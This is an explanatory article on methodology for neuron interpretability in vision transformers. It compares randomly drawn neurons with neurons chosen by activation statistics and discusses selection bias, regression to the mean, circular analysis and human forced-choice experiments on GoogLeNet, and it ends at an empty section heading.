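# Random neurons and neurons chosen by activation statistics: comparing their interpretability in vision transformers

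## Neurons, activation statistics and interpretability scores in vision transformers

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches. People who study how such networks work often start with the neuron, the smallest part with an output of its own. They collect the images that activate a neuron most strongly and look for a feature those images share, such as stripes or dog ears. The shared feature can be obvious, or there may seem to be none. A neuron is called monosemantic if it responds to one coherent visual feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones.

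A vision transformer has tens of thousands of neurons, so most studies examine only some of them. Some studies choose neurons at random, and others choose them by an activation statistic, which is a number that summarises a neuron's behaviour over a set of images, such as its highest activation or the share of images on which it is active. Whether neurons chosen by an activation statistic are easier to understand than randomly chosen ones depends on several definitions, starting with what it means for a neuron to be active on an image.

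### From patches to neurons

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, built the vision transformer (ViT) with as few changes as possible to the transformer already used for text. The model cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ patches of $P \times P$ pixels, so a 224 × 224 image with 16 × 16 patches gives 196 patches. A learned matrix turns each patch into a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in the "Base" size), and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position to produce a token. The model then places a class token before the patch tokens, which brings the sequence in this example to 197 tokens. The class token starts as a learned vector and corresponds to no part of the image.

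These tokens pass through a stack of identical blocks, each with two steps:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell .$$

Here $z_\ell$ holds all tokens after block $\ell$, and LN is layer normalisation. MSA is self-attention, which updates each token with a weighted sum of information from all tokens, using weights computed from the tokens themselves. The class token gathers information from the whole image in this way. MLP is the feed-forward network, which applies the same parameters to each token separately.

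The neurons are inside the feed-forward network. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, write its hidden layer at token $t$ as

$$m_t = \phi(W_{\mathrm{in}} h_t + b_{\mathrm{in}}),$$

where $h_t$ is the token's vector and $\phi$ a nonlinear function. Each coordinate of $m_t$ is one neuron. It takes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the token, adds a constant and passes the total through $\phi$; the outcome is its activation. A second matrix, $W_{\mathrm{out}}$, then leads back to 768 numbers. Every neuron has its own column in that matrix, so its activation sets how much of one fixed vector the block adds to the token.

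ViT-B/16, the Base model with patches of 16 pixels, has 12 blocks of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total. The Large model has 98,304 and the Huge model 163,840. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) estimate that it would cost around 25,000 US dollars to test with human participants the roughly seven thousand units of GoogLeNet, an older and much smaller convolutional network. At the same price per unit, testing every neuron in ViT-B/16 once would cost about 130,000 dollars.

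### One neuron, 197 activations

Because the feed-forward network runs on every token, a neuron in ViT-B/16 has 197 activations for each image. Over 50,000 images, the number Dravid and colleagues use for their vision models, that makes 9.85 million activations per neuron. To rank images by how strongly they activate a neuron, a study must first reduce each image's 197 activations to one number. It can take the mean over the patches, the maximum over the patches, or the value at the class token alone.

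The choice matters more than it may seem. Take two invented neurons, A and B, three images, and only four patches per image.

| Neuron and image | Patch activations | Mean over patches | Maximum over patches | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, image 1 | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 2 | 8 | 0.5 |
| A, image 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A, image 3 | 1, 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B, image 1 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 0 |
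| B, image 2 | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 0 |
| B, image 3 | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 0 |

The top-activating image of neuron A is image 2 by the mean, image 1 by the maximum and image 3 by the class token, so describing A from its top image would give three different descriptions. The ranking of the neurons also changes. Averaged over the three images, B is more active by the patch mean (2.5 against 2), but A is more active by the maximum (4.3 against 3) and by the class token (1.8 against 0). A rule such as "examine the most active neurons" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the reduction.

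With 196 patches the effect is stronger. If a neuron reaches 8 on one patch of an image and stays at zero on the rest, its patch mean is 0.04, and the image ranks below one that produces 0.05 on every patch. The mean favours textures and backgrounds, while the maximum favours small objects. Dravid and colleagues rank images by the patch mean, and Zimmermann and colleagues average over the feature map when they measure a channel of a convolutional network. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that max pooling was by far the most effective way to combine the tokens into a model's final image embedding. That result concerns the quality of the embedding and does not show that the maximum also gives the most understandable neurons.

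*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) describes two standard forms of output, in which the model either averages the patch tokens after the last block or reads the class token. In a model that reads the class token, no attention step follows the last feed-forward network, so the activations of that block's neurons at the patch tokens cannot affect the classification. When images are ranked by such a neuron's mean activation over patches, the top images may look coherent even though that activity has no effect on the model's output. This problem cannot arise in a model that averages its patch tokens and has no class token.

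Patch tokens and the class token also carry different content. Joseph, in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, applied a ViT's final classifier to every patch token of a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet. The cat patches were classified as cat and the toilet patches as toilet, although the model was trained only to predict one label from the class token. But patches can also hold global information, and Joseph lists as an open problem why they do so in the upper layers of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. After several layers of attention, a high activation at a patch may therefore be caused by something elsewhere in the image. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) notes that the two kinds of token have distinct statistical properties, which is a reason to exclude the class token from a patch average,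 or at least to report that it is included.

### The usual activation statistics

Suppose a study has chosen a reduction, and let $a_i$ be a neuron's activation on image $i$ of $n$ images. The table gives the usual statistics and their values for two idealised neurons whose activations are always either 0 or 1. The "rare" neuron is active on 1% of the images, and the "common" neuron is active on half of them.

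| Statistic | Definition | Rare neuron | Common neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i$ | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | $\max_i a_i$ | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | $\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i-\mu)^2$ | 0.0099 | 0.25 |
| Firing frequency | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[a_i > \theta]$, with $0 \le \theta < 1$ | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Kurtosis | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(\frac{a_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$ | 98 | 1 |

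Kurtosis measures how much of a neuron's variation comes from a few extreme values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and many studies subtract that 3 and report excess kurtosis. The example shows that these statistics do not all measure the same property. Selecting for the highest variance picks the common neuron, while selecting for the highest kurtosis picks the rare one. The maximum does not distinguish the two. It is also the statistic most sensitive to one unusual image, because it depends on a single activation, and adding images can raise it but never lower it. A variance close to zero marks a dead neuron, one whose activation hardly changes over the images used.

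Another difficulty is that some activation statistics depend on scale. If a neuron's activations were doubled and its outgoing weights halved, the network would compute the same function, but the neuron's mean and maximum would double and its variance would quadruple, while its kurtosis would not change. A ranking by raw mean, maximum or variance may therefore reflect little more than differences in scale between layers, unless the study normalises within layers.

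Class selectivity needs labelled images. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, computed a unit's mean activation for each class and defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the mean for the class with the highest mean and $\mu_{-\max}$ the mean over all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit with the same average activity in every class and 1 for a unit active in one class only. As Morcos and colleagues point out, it does not measure information well, since a unit with a little information about every class scores low. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) uses the same index, likewise on convolutional feature maps that it first averages to one number per image.

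*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) defines an older index with nearly the same name. This "class selectivity index" is derived from the labels of a neuron's top-activating images, weighted by how strongly each image activates it. The two indices can differ widely. For example, in a dataset with 50 images in each of 1,000 classes, a neuron might have activation 1 on every image except five zebra photographs, on which it reaches 10. Its mean activation is 1.9 on zebras and 1 elsewhere, so the index of Morcos and colleagues is 0.31. The older index, computed from only the top five images, is at its maximum of 1 because all five show zebras. Which description is fairer depends on whether one cares about a neuron's peak activations or its behaviour across all images, and interpretability scores differ on the same point.

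Kurtosis can be misleading in a similar way. Dravid and colleagues use excess kurtosis to measure selectivity, but they compute it from the similarity between a neuron's output weights and the words in the vocabulary, without running any images or text through the model. They report it only for language models, and vision models have no comparable vocabulary to project onto.

### "Firing" and "sparse" when nothing is exactly zero

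Several of these ideas come from networks with rectified linear units (ReLU), where $\phi(x) = \max(0, x)$. The networks of Morcos and colleagues are of this kind. A ReLU unit is either exactly off or on, so "how often does it fire?" has a plain answer. The ViT of Dosovitskiy and colleagues uses the Gaussian error linear unit instead:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. For large positive inputs GELU returns almost the input itself, and for very negative inputs almost zero. In between it dips below zero, to a minimum of about −0.17 near $x = -0.75$. An input of −1.5 still gives −0.10.

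For GELU neurons, it is better to define firing as a positive activation than as a nonzero one, because nearly every neuron is nonzero on nearly every token. GELU, like ReLU, is positive exactly when its input is. Zimmermann and colleagues similarly measure sparseness by the fraction of non-positive values in a unit's feature map and by the fraction of images on which the whole map is non-positive. They describe both measures in terms of zeros after ReLU. One can compute the same fractions for a GELU neuron, but that description no longer applies because the non-positive values are not zeros. An activation of 0.001 also counts as firing just as much as an activation of 5.

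Averaging over patches makes the problem worse because it can hide a strong local response. Suppose that a neuron's activation is 8 on one patch of an image and −0.1 on the other 195, which gives a patch mean of −0.06. On a second image, every input to the neuron is around −4, so all its activations and their mean are close to zero. The second image then ranks above the first, although only the first produced a strong response. If a neuron counts as firing when its mean is above zero, this one fired on neither image.

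Measuring how often a GELU neuron fires therefore requires an explicit threshold $\theta$, and each obvious choice has a drawback. With a fixed value, the firing frequency depends on the scale of the neuron's activations. A fraction of the neuron's own maximum depends on a single image. The neuron's own 95th percentile gives every neuron a firing frequency of 5% by construction, so the frequency can't be used to choose between neurons. Kurtosis needs no threshold and is probably the safer measure of sparseness here, though its value depends on whether it is computed over tokens or over images.

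GELU also allows the class selectivity index to fall outside its usual range of 0 to 1, because class means can be negative, which ReLU prevents. For example, a neuron whose highest class mean is 0.05 and whose other classes average −0.04 gets an index of 9. Setting negative activations to zero before averaging restores the range, but the result describes a slightly different neuron from the one in the network.

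It is not settled how sparse vision transformers are. Joseph and colleagues studied this with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a small number of active learned features. For a CLIP vision model, they needed about 500 or more active features per patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token in the small language model GPT-2. Five hundred is still only 1% of the dictionary's 49,152 features. They suggest several explanations for the difference, including that the vision model spreads an image over only about 50 patches while GPT-2 handles 1,024 tokens. These are counts of learned features, so they are at most a hint about neurons.

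### What counts as understanding a neuron

An interpretability score measures how well a person or a model can describe or predict what activates a neuron. The scores belong to four families. In forced-choice tests, people look at example images for a neuron and then decide which of two new images activates it more. Zimmermann and colleagues use the share of correct answers as the score, where guessing would give 0.5. The second family relies on a model's judgment. Dravid and colleagues give GPT-5.4 a neuron's 20 top-activating images, with maps of where the neuron was active, and ask whether a single visual feature explains them all. They report the result for a set of neurons as the percentage of yes answers. Prediction scores measure how well a person or a model can use a written explanation of a neuron to predict its activations on further inputs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) traces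 the automated version to work on language models, where one model writes the explanation and a model then uses it to simulate the activations or only to detect which texts activate the neuron, which takes far less computation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), the score of a simulation is the correlation between predicted and real activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses people as the predictors and subtracts their accuracy without an explanation from their accuracy with one. Similarity scores, the fourth family, need neither a judge nor an explanation. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) converts a unit's example images into vectors that represent their meaning, then computes how clear their common theme is ("clarity") and whether they contain several distinct themes ("polysemanticity"). It also compares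 these measures with human perception in a user study.

These scores can disagree about the same neuron. For example, a neuron might respond to both dogs and car wheels. A participant in a forced-choice test who sees dogs and wheels among the examples can correctly choose a wheel over an empty beach. The neuron then gets a high score, although a judge looking for a single feature would call it polysemantic. A similarity score could also rate a neuron for stripes poorly if its top images are zebras, shirts and fences and the vectors being compared mostly encode the kind of object in the picture. Dravid and colleagues guard against this mistake in their prompt by instructing the judge to count a shared texture or pattern even if the objects differ.

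### Four things called random

Comparisons with "random" are common in this literature, and the word refers to at least four different things.

Random neurons are real neurons of a trained network, drawn by chance from a stated population. The drawing procedure can matter. Convolutional networks tend to have more units in their later layers, so a uniform draw over all units would favour those layers. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore draw a layer first and then a unit within it. In ViT-B/16 every block has the same number of neurons, so both procedures give each neuron the same chance, 1 in 36,864. The choice of population can matter too. Dravid and colleagues study Rosetta neurons, whose activation patterns recur in an independently trained model, and draw their random neurons only from the rest.

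The term "random images" describes how the inputs were chosen, and the neuron under study may have been chosen in any way. To check their automated judge, Dravid and colleagues had it predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. Five were the next highest in the neuron's ranking after the 20 the judge had already seen, and the other five came at random from the lower half of that ranking. Restricting the random draw to the lower half makes the test easier than drawing from the whole collection would.

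A random direction, unlike a random neuron, is a weighted sum of all the neurons in a layer, with weights set by chance. In a layer of 3,072 neurons and with a weight vector of length 1, a typical weight is about 0.018, so no single neuron dominates the sum. Morcos and colleagues use "single direction" for one unit as well as for any linear combination of units, and they test reliance on random directions by adding noise to all units at once. Comparing neurons with random directions helps to show whether individual neurons are special or whether any mixture of them would look equally meaningful. It can also show that an interpretability score is too generous. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) scored directions taken from the weights of a small language model and found most of them no more interpretable than directions from a randomly generated matrix.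 Its new method for reading the directions also raised the random matrix's scores, so without that matrix the improvement would have looked far larger than it was.

Randomly initialised networks have the same architecture as the trained model but have not been trained. Dravid and colleagues ran their search for matching neurons on such networks to test whether the procedure produces matches by itself. An untrained network can show what training contributes to a score, but not which neurons of a trained network deserve attention.

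For the question of selection, the relevant comparison is with random neurons. Let $s(u)$ be the interpretability score of neuron $u$, $S$ the selected set and $R$ a random control set from the same model. The quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{u \in S} s(u) \;-\; \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{u \in R} s(u).$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the neurons chosen by that selection rule are easier to understand on average, as measured by that score. Both averages have to come from the same images, reduction and judge. Even then, a rule that picks neurons by their activations may use the same evidence as the score.

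## How the choice of neurons changes what an average score means

The average score of a random sample estimates the average of the population it was drawn from. In a pilot study on two convolutional networks, Zimmermann and colleagues found that scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, and in the main study they tested 84 units per model. With those numbers, the standard error of the average is $0.15/\sqrt{84}$, or about 0.016. This error barely depends on the size of the network, so 84 neurons give about as precise an estimate for a model with 98,304 neurons as for one with 5,000.

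The average score of a selected set of neurons estimates the average for all neurons that fit the selection rule. Scoring more of these neurons makes the estimate more precise but does not move it toward the population average. The difference between the two averages depends on how the selection rule is related to the score.

### The selection gap

Let $w(u)$ be 1 if the rule selects neuron $u$ and 0 if it does not, and let $E$ stand for an average over the whole population. Then $E[w]$ is the share of neurons that the rule selects, and the average score of those neurons is $E[ws]/E[w]$. Subtracting the population average gives the selection gap:

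$$\frac{E[ws]}{E[w]} - E[s] = \frac{E[ws] - E[w]\,E[s]}{E[w]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, s)}{E[w]} .$$

This result is exact for any distribution of scores. For example, if three of ten neurons score 0.9, four score 0.8 and three score 0.7, the population average is 0.8. If a rule selects one neuron that scores 0.9 and one that scores 0.8, $E[ws]$ is 0.17 and $E[w]$ is 0.2, so the covariance is 0.17 − 0.16 = 0.01 and the gap is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. Direct calculation gives the same gap, since the two selected neurons average 0.85.

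The same formula covers random draws that favour some neurons over others, if $w(u)$ is the probability of drawing neuron $u$. Suppose a convolutional network has one layer of 100 units with an average score of 0.9 and another of 900 units with an average of 0.8. The average over all units is 0.81. A study that first draws a layer and then a unit within it, as Zimmermann and colleagues do, would estimate 0.85, because each layer counts equally. Both averages are correct for the different populations they describe.

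To see how large the gap is likely to be, suppose that a study ranks neurons by an activation statistic and selects the top fraction $q$. Let $x$ be the statistic, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let $\sigma$ now be the standard deviation of the scores and $\rho$ the correlation between $x$ and the score. If $x$ and $s$ are jointly normal, neurons with statistic $x$ score on average $\rho\sigma x$ above the population average. The remaining step is to find the average $x$ of the selected neurons. These are the neurons above a cut-off $z$, which a fraction $q$ of a standard normal distribution exceeds. Their average is

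$$\frac{1}{q}\int_z^\infty x\,\varphi(x)\,dx = \frac{\varphi(z)}{q},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, and the gap is therefore

$$\rho\,\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{q}.$$

For the top tenth, $z$ is 1.28 and $\varphi(z)/q$ is 1.755. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.15$, the gain is 0.2 × 0.15 × 1.755 = 0.053, or about 5 percentage points. With $\rho = 0$, there is no gain at any cut-off. The table lists the gain in percentage points for other values, with $\sigma = 0.15$ throughout.

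| Neurons selected | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.2$ | $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Top quarter | 0 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Top tenth | 0 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 13.2 |
| Top hundredth | 0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 |

Tightening the cut-off from the top tenth to the top hundredth discards nine in ten of the selected neurons but raises the gap by only half. The correlation $\rho$ matters more, and it may be small. Zimmermann and colleagues, for instance, found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a unit activates and how well people understand it. If $\rho$ is negative, the rule picks neurons that are harder to understand than average.

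The normal model is only approximate. Scores in a forced-choice test can't exceed 1, so if the population average is about 0.8, a gap of 20 points would require every selected neuron to have a perfect score. A correlation can also miss a nonlinear relation. Suppose that neurons in the lowest, middle and highest thirds of firing frequency score 0.7, 0.9 and 0.7. With the thirds coded as −1, 0 and 1, the correlation is zero, yet selecting the top third lowers the average from 0.77 to 0.70. The covariance formula still gives the right answer in such cases because it uses which neurons were selected, not the statistic used to select them.

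A gap in average score between selected and random neurons also doesn't show what caused it. A ranking by raw maximum activation may mostly reflect differences in scale between layers. If the layers with the largest activations happen to contain the most understandable neurons, the selected set will score well even if the maximum is unrelated to the score within any one layer.

### What a random control set can and cannot show

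The gap above compares selected neurons with the whole population, which includes the selected neurons themselves. Comparing them with the unselected neurons gives a larger difference. Write $\bar{s}_S$ for the average of the selected neurons, $\bar{s}_U$ for that of the unselected ones and $\bar{s}$ for the population average. Since $\bar{s} = q\,\bar{s}_S + (1-q)\,\bar{s}_U$,

$$\bar{s}_S - \bar{s} = (1-q)\,(\bar{s}_S - \bar{s}_U).$$

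In the example of ten neurons, the eight unselected ones average 0.7875. The selected pair averages 6.25 points more than they do, but only 5 points more than the population, because the pair makes up a fifth of the population and 6.25 × (1 − 0.2) = 5. Comparing selected neurons with the population therefore understates how far they are from the unselected ones. The understatement is slight when the top tenth is selected, where a gap of 5.3 points to the population corresponds to one of 5.8 points to the unselected neurons. When the top half is selected, the gap to the unselected neurons is twice the gap to the population.

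The population is the right reference for measuring how much a researcher gains by following the rule instead of picking neurons blindly, and the unselected neurons are the right reference for measuring how the two kinds of neuron differ. Dravid and colleagues make the second comparison, because they draw their random neurons only from those that are not Rosetta neurons. Results from studies that use different references should be compared only after they are converted with the factor $1-q$.

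A random control set can be used to estimate what a typical neuron is like and to test whether a selection rule finds better neurons than random choice. The test needs a fair number of neurons. With 84 in each set and a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the difference is about 0.023, so the 5-point gain from the example would be only a little over twice its standard error.

The average score of a random control set is not a chance level, because its neurons come from a trained network and many of them may respond to recognisable features. In the experiments of Zimmermann and colleagues, the forced-choice task sets the chance level at 0.5, but randomly drawn units scored about 0.8 in the easiest version. Suppose one study reports 0.82 for selected neurons and 0.80 for random ones, and another reports 0.55 and 0.53. Selection raises the score by 0.02 in both, but people understand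 both sets fairly well in the first study and barely understand either in the second. A small difference between selected and random neurons is therefore no evidence that the selected ones are meaningless.

### Regression to the mean

So far the score has been treated as if a study could measure it exactly. In practice a study sees the true score plus an error:

$$s = t + e .$$

Zimmermann and colleagues collected answers from 30 people per unit. If a unit's true score is 0.8, the randomness of the answers alone gives the proportion of correct answers a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/30}$, or about 0.073. Combined with a standard deviation of 0.13 in the true scores, this gives the measured scores a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.13^2 + 0.073^2} \approx 0.15$, the same as in the pilot study.

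Now suppose that a study scores many neurons, keeps the half with the highest scores and reports the average of that half. For the top half, $\varphi(z)/q$ is 0.798, so the selected neurons appear to be 0.798 × 0.149 = 0.119 above average, or about 12 points. Part of this advantage comes from lucky answers, which put some of the neurons in the top half. True differences account for $0.13^2/(0.13^2 + 0.073^2) = 0.76$ of the measured variance, so when new participants score the same neurons, the expected advantage is 0.76 × 11.9, or about 9 points instead of 12.

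This is regression to the mean, and it gets worse as measurements get noisier. With 10 people per neuron instead of 30, the top half would appear to be about 14 points above average but would retest at about 7 points above. More noise therefore makes the selection less accurate while making the reported advantage larger. Even if every neuron had the same true score of 0.8, the top half would appear to be about 6 points above average with 30 people per neuron, and that advantage would disappear on a retest.

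The covariance formula separates the two parts:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, s)}{E[w]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, t)}{E[w]} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, e)}{E[w]} .$$

The term with $t$ is the real difference between the selected neurons and the population, which is 9 points in the example. The term with $e$ is the difference due to error, which is 3 points. The error term is zero if the selection is unrelated to the errors in the score. For instance, if a study selects neurons by an activation statistic before any participant sees them, noise in the participants' answers doesn't bias the average. The noise lowers the measured $\rho$ but raises the measured $\sigma$ in the same proportion, so the expected gap doesn't change.

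An activation statistic can still share errors with the score if both come from the same images. Suppose a collection contains five near-identical photographs of one zebra, and a neuron responds strongly to some detail in them, such as a fence post. These five high activations give the neuron high kurtosis, so a rule based on kurtosis selects it. The photographs also top its list of activating images, so a judge who sees them reports that the neuron clearly responds to zebras. In a collection without the duplicates, the neuron might have neither high kurtosis nor an apparent zebra theme, so the duplicates have raised both $w$ and $e$.

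### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have argued about this problem at length, because they too record from many places and analyse only a few. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) use "double dipping" to mean selecting data and then analysing the selection with the same data. They object to it whenever the result would depend on the selection criterion even if there were no real effect (the null hypothesis).

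Their main demonstration uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity in small volumes called voxels. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the data to select voxels that responded differently in any two conditions. They then split the data into a training half and a test half and tried to decode, from the selected voxels, what kind of object a person had seen and which judgement the person had made. Both accuracies were above 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. They got equivalent results when they applied the same procedure to random numbers.

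When the researchers repeated the analysis without using the test half to choose voxels, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, the judgement could no longer be decoded, and accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75%, which was still significant. The original finding about the judgement was therefore an artefact, and the one about the kind of object was real but inflated. Splitting the data into training and test halves had not prevented this, because they had already used both halves to choose the voxels. A study of neurons faces the same risk if it tests explanations on images it had already used to choose the neurons.

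Another of their simulations is even closer to the study of artificial neurons. They gave 500 simulated channels random responses to four conditions and grouped the channels by the condition in which each responded most. The group averages then showed strong and highly significant preferences, although the data were noise. Anyone who sorts neurons by the image class that activates them most, and then plots each group's average activation on the same images, would get some of this effect from the sorting alone.

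A selection criterion can bias a result even when the two look unrelated. Kriegeskorte and colleagues show that selecting voxels by the sum of their responses to two conditions can bias the difference between those responses if one condition has more data than the other. The condition with less data has the noisier average, so voxels with a high sum tend to be those where that noise was positive.

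Kriegeskorte and colleagues also found that 57 of 134 fMRI papers (42%) published in five leading journals in 2008 contained at least one such analysis. Another 20 gave too little information to tell. They do not conclude that the main claims of the 57 papers were false, since the distorted result was not always central and the distortion may often have been small.

They distinguish this error, circular analysis, from selective reporting, in which each published result is accurate but only some results are published. They compare selective reporting to including only some of one's photographs in a report, and circular analysis to retouching them. The two correspond to the two terms of the formula above. If a study selects neurons by an independent rule, their average score is accurate for that subset and misleads only readers who take the subset for the whole network. If the selection also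 favors neurons whose scores are too high because of measurement error, the average is too high even for the subset.

*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* disputes the general claim that using data more than once invalidates statistical inference. The formula supports a moderate version of this objection, because reuse does harm only if it makes $w$ and $e$ covary. But that is hard to rule out by inspection, and I doubt most studies of neurons could rule it out without a second set of images.

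In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (2010), Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues set out where five researchers with different views agreed. All five accepted that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size, but they disagreed on whether such estimates should ever be published. Martin Lindquist considered them tolerable, with a caveat, in a study that aims to detect whether an effect exists and uses a sound test for it. Edward Vul considered them meaningless for inference because nobody knows how inflated they are. The dispute over hand-picked neurons also involves this difference between showing that something exists and measuring how large it is.

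### Hand-picked examples and claims that something exists

Many papers on artificial neurons show a few striking examples that the authors found by looking through images, without stating a rule for choosing them. Readers don't know what fraction of neurons the authors passed over or how closely the authors' taste matches the interpretability score, so they can't estimate how much the average score of these examples differs from that of randomly chosen neurons.

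Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that visual inspection invites cherry-picking, intentional or not. A vivid picture can make researchers feel they understand a network even if it represents the network badly. They argue that pictures of what activates a single neuron encourage three assumptions that researchers often leave untested: that the picture represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of what the network does, and that the neuron is representative of the network. A random sample addresses only the third, because the other two don't depend on which neurons are chosen. Leavitt and Morcos recommend that authors who use individual examples show where those examples fall in the distribution of the quantity of interest.

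Picking out the best examples is a proper method when the claim is that neurons of a certain kind exist, because one well-tested example is enough. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) did this for language models. It used sparse probing, which searches for small groups of neurons whose activations reveal a given feature, and showed some of the cleanest monosemantic and polysemantic neurons it found. It presented them as a reason to hope that people can understand much of the structure in these models. The examples support the claim that such neurons exist, whatever the average neuron is like.

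A random sample would be poorly suited to this purpose. Suppose that 0.1% of the neurons in ViT-B/16, about 37 of them, each respond to one feature with perfect clarity. The probability that a random sample of 84 contains at least one is $1 - 0.999^{84}$, or 8%. Even if 1% of neurons were that clear, the sample would miss all of them 43% of the time. If none of the 84 neurons is clear, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3.5% of all neurons are, which could still be nearly 1,300 neurons in ViT-B/16.

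Leavitt and Morcos argue that existence claims, though testable, are usually weak. Their example is the hypothesis that if feature selectivity matters to a network, the network should contain feature-selective neurons. Finding some would confirm the prediction, but a certain number might appear by chance, and selective neurons might exist even if selectivity did not matter. They allow that proof of existence carries more weight when there was strong evidence against it beforehand. That seems right, since one good example is informative when many people doubt that any neuron in a large model has a clear meaning. Once nobody doubts it, another example adds little, and the open question becomes how common such neurons are.

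A claim that some interpretable neurons exist also needs protection against regression to the mean, and it needs more protection when the search covers more neurons. Suppose that people understood no neuron in ViT-B/16 and guessed on every trial. With 30 answers per neuron, each neuron would have a probability of about 0.00016 of getting 25 or more correct. Across 36,864 neurons, about six would score at least 0.83 by luck. A paper could display those six as interpretable, but with fresh trials they would average 15 correct answers out of 30.

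## Human experiments on randomly drawn neurons

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people can predict activations inside GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Each unit is a feature map, the grid of activations that one filter produces across an image, averaged to one number per image. In every trial, a participant sees nine images with very high activations on one side of the screen and nine with very low activations on the other. Between them are two new photographs, the query images, one from each end of the ranking of images by activation. The participant has to pick the one with the high activation.

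Ten people who knew convolutional networks chose correctly in 92% of trials when the example images were photographs, and in 82% when the examples were synthetic images optimised to activate the feature map. Without examples, their accuracy was close to chance.

### Hand-picked and random feature maps in GoogLeNet

These ten participants saw 45 feature maps. The researchers drew 36 of them at random, one from each of the four parallel branches in each of GoogLeNet's nine modules. They picked the other nine, one per module, because the maps looked interpretable. Most of these nine came from an overview of particularly interpretable maps that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published in 2017.

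People did slightly better on the hand-picked maps. The difference was not significant with photographs (p = 0.59) or synthetic images (p = 0.18) alone, but it was significant in an analysis of variance that combined the two (p = 0.035). Borowski and colleagues conclude that the effect, if it exists, is small.

That conclusion is stronger than the design allows. With photographs, the overall average was 92%, so even perfect scores on the hand-picked maps would have been only about 8 points higher. Nine maps also give an imprecise average. If scores vary between units with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the difference is $0.15\sqrt{1/9 + 1/36}$, or about 0.056 (5.6 points), which makes a true advantage of 5 points too small to detect reliably. Scores probably vary less near the ceiling, but the standard deviation would have to be less than half as large for 5 points to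 equal two standard errors.

The significant result has problems too. The tests treat the participants as the sample, and all ten saw the same nine hand-picked maps. At best, the result shows that other people would also find these nine maps easier, and it is little evidence about the effect of hand-picking in general. All nine maps came from the pooling branch of their module, while the random maps came from all four branches, so a difference between branches could have produced the effect or hidden a larger one. People also picked the nine maps by eye, so the comparison does not test any activation statistic.

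Scores for individual maps also depended heavily on the examples. For one map, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with synthetic examples, but nine did with photographs. For another map it was the other way round. The examples for easy maps tended to show clear object parts or shapes, while those for difficult maps were often diverse. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right image at all.

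A second experiment tested 23 people on 80 randomly drawn feature maps. Laypeople did about as well as experts. Accuracy with photographs was 73% when participants saw a single high-activation example and 91% when they saw nine high-activation and nine low-activation ones. Some participants in the first experiment had said that if one query image clearly belonged with the low-activation examples, they knew the other had to be the answer. People can use this strategy, which became important in later work, without knowing what activates the unit.

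### Nine models, including two transformers

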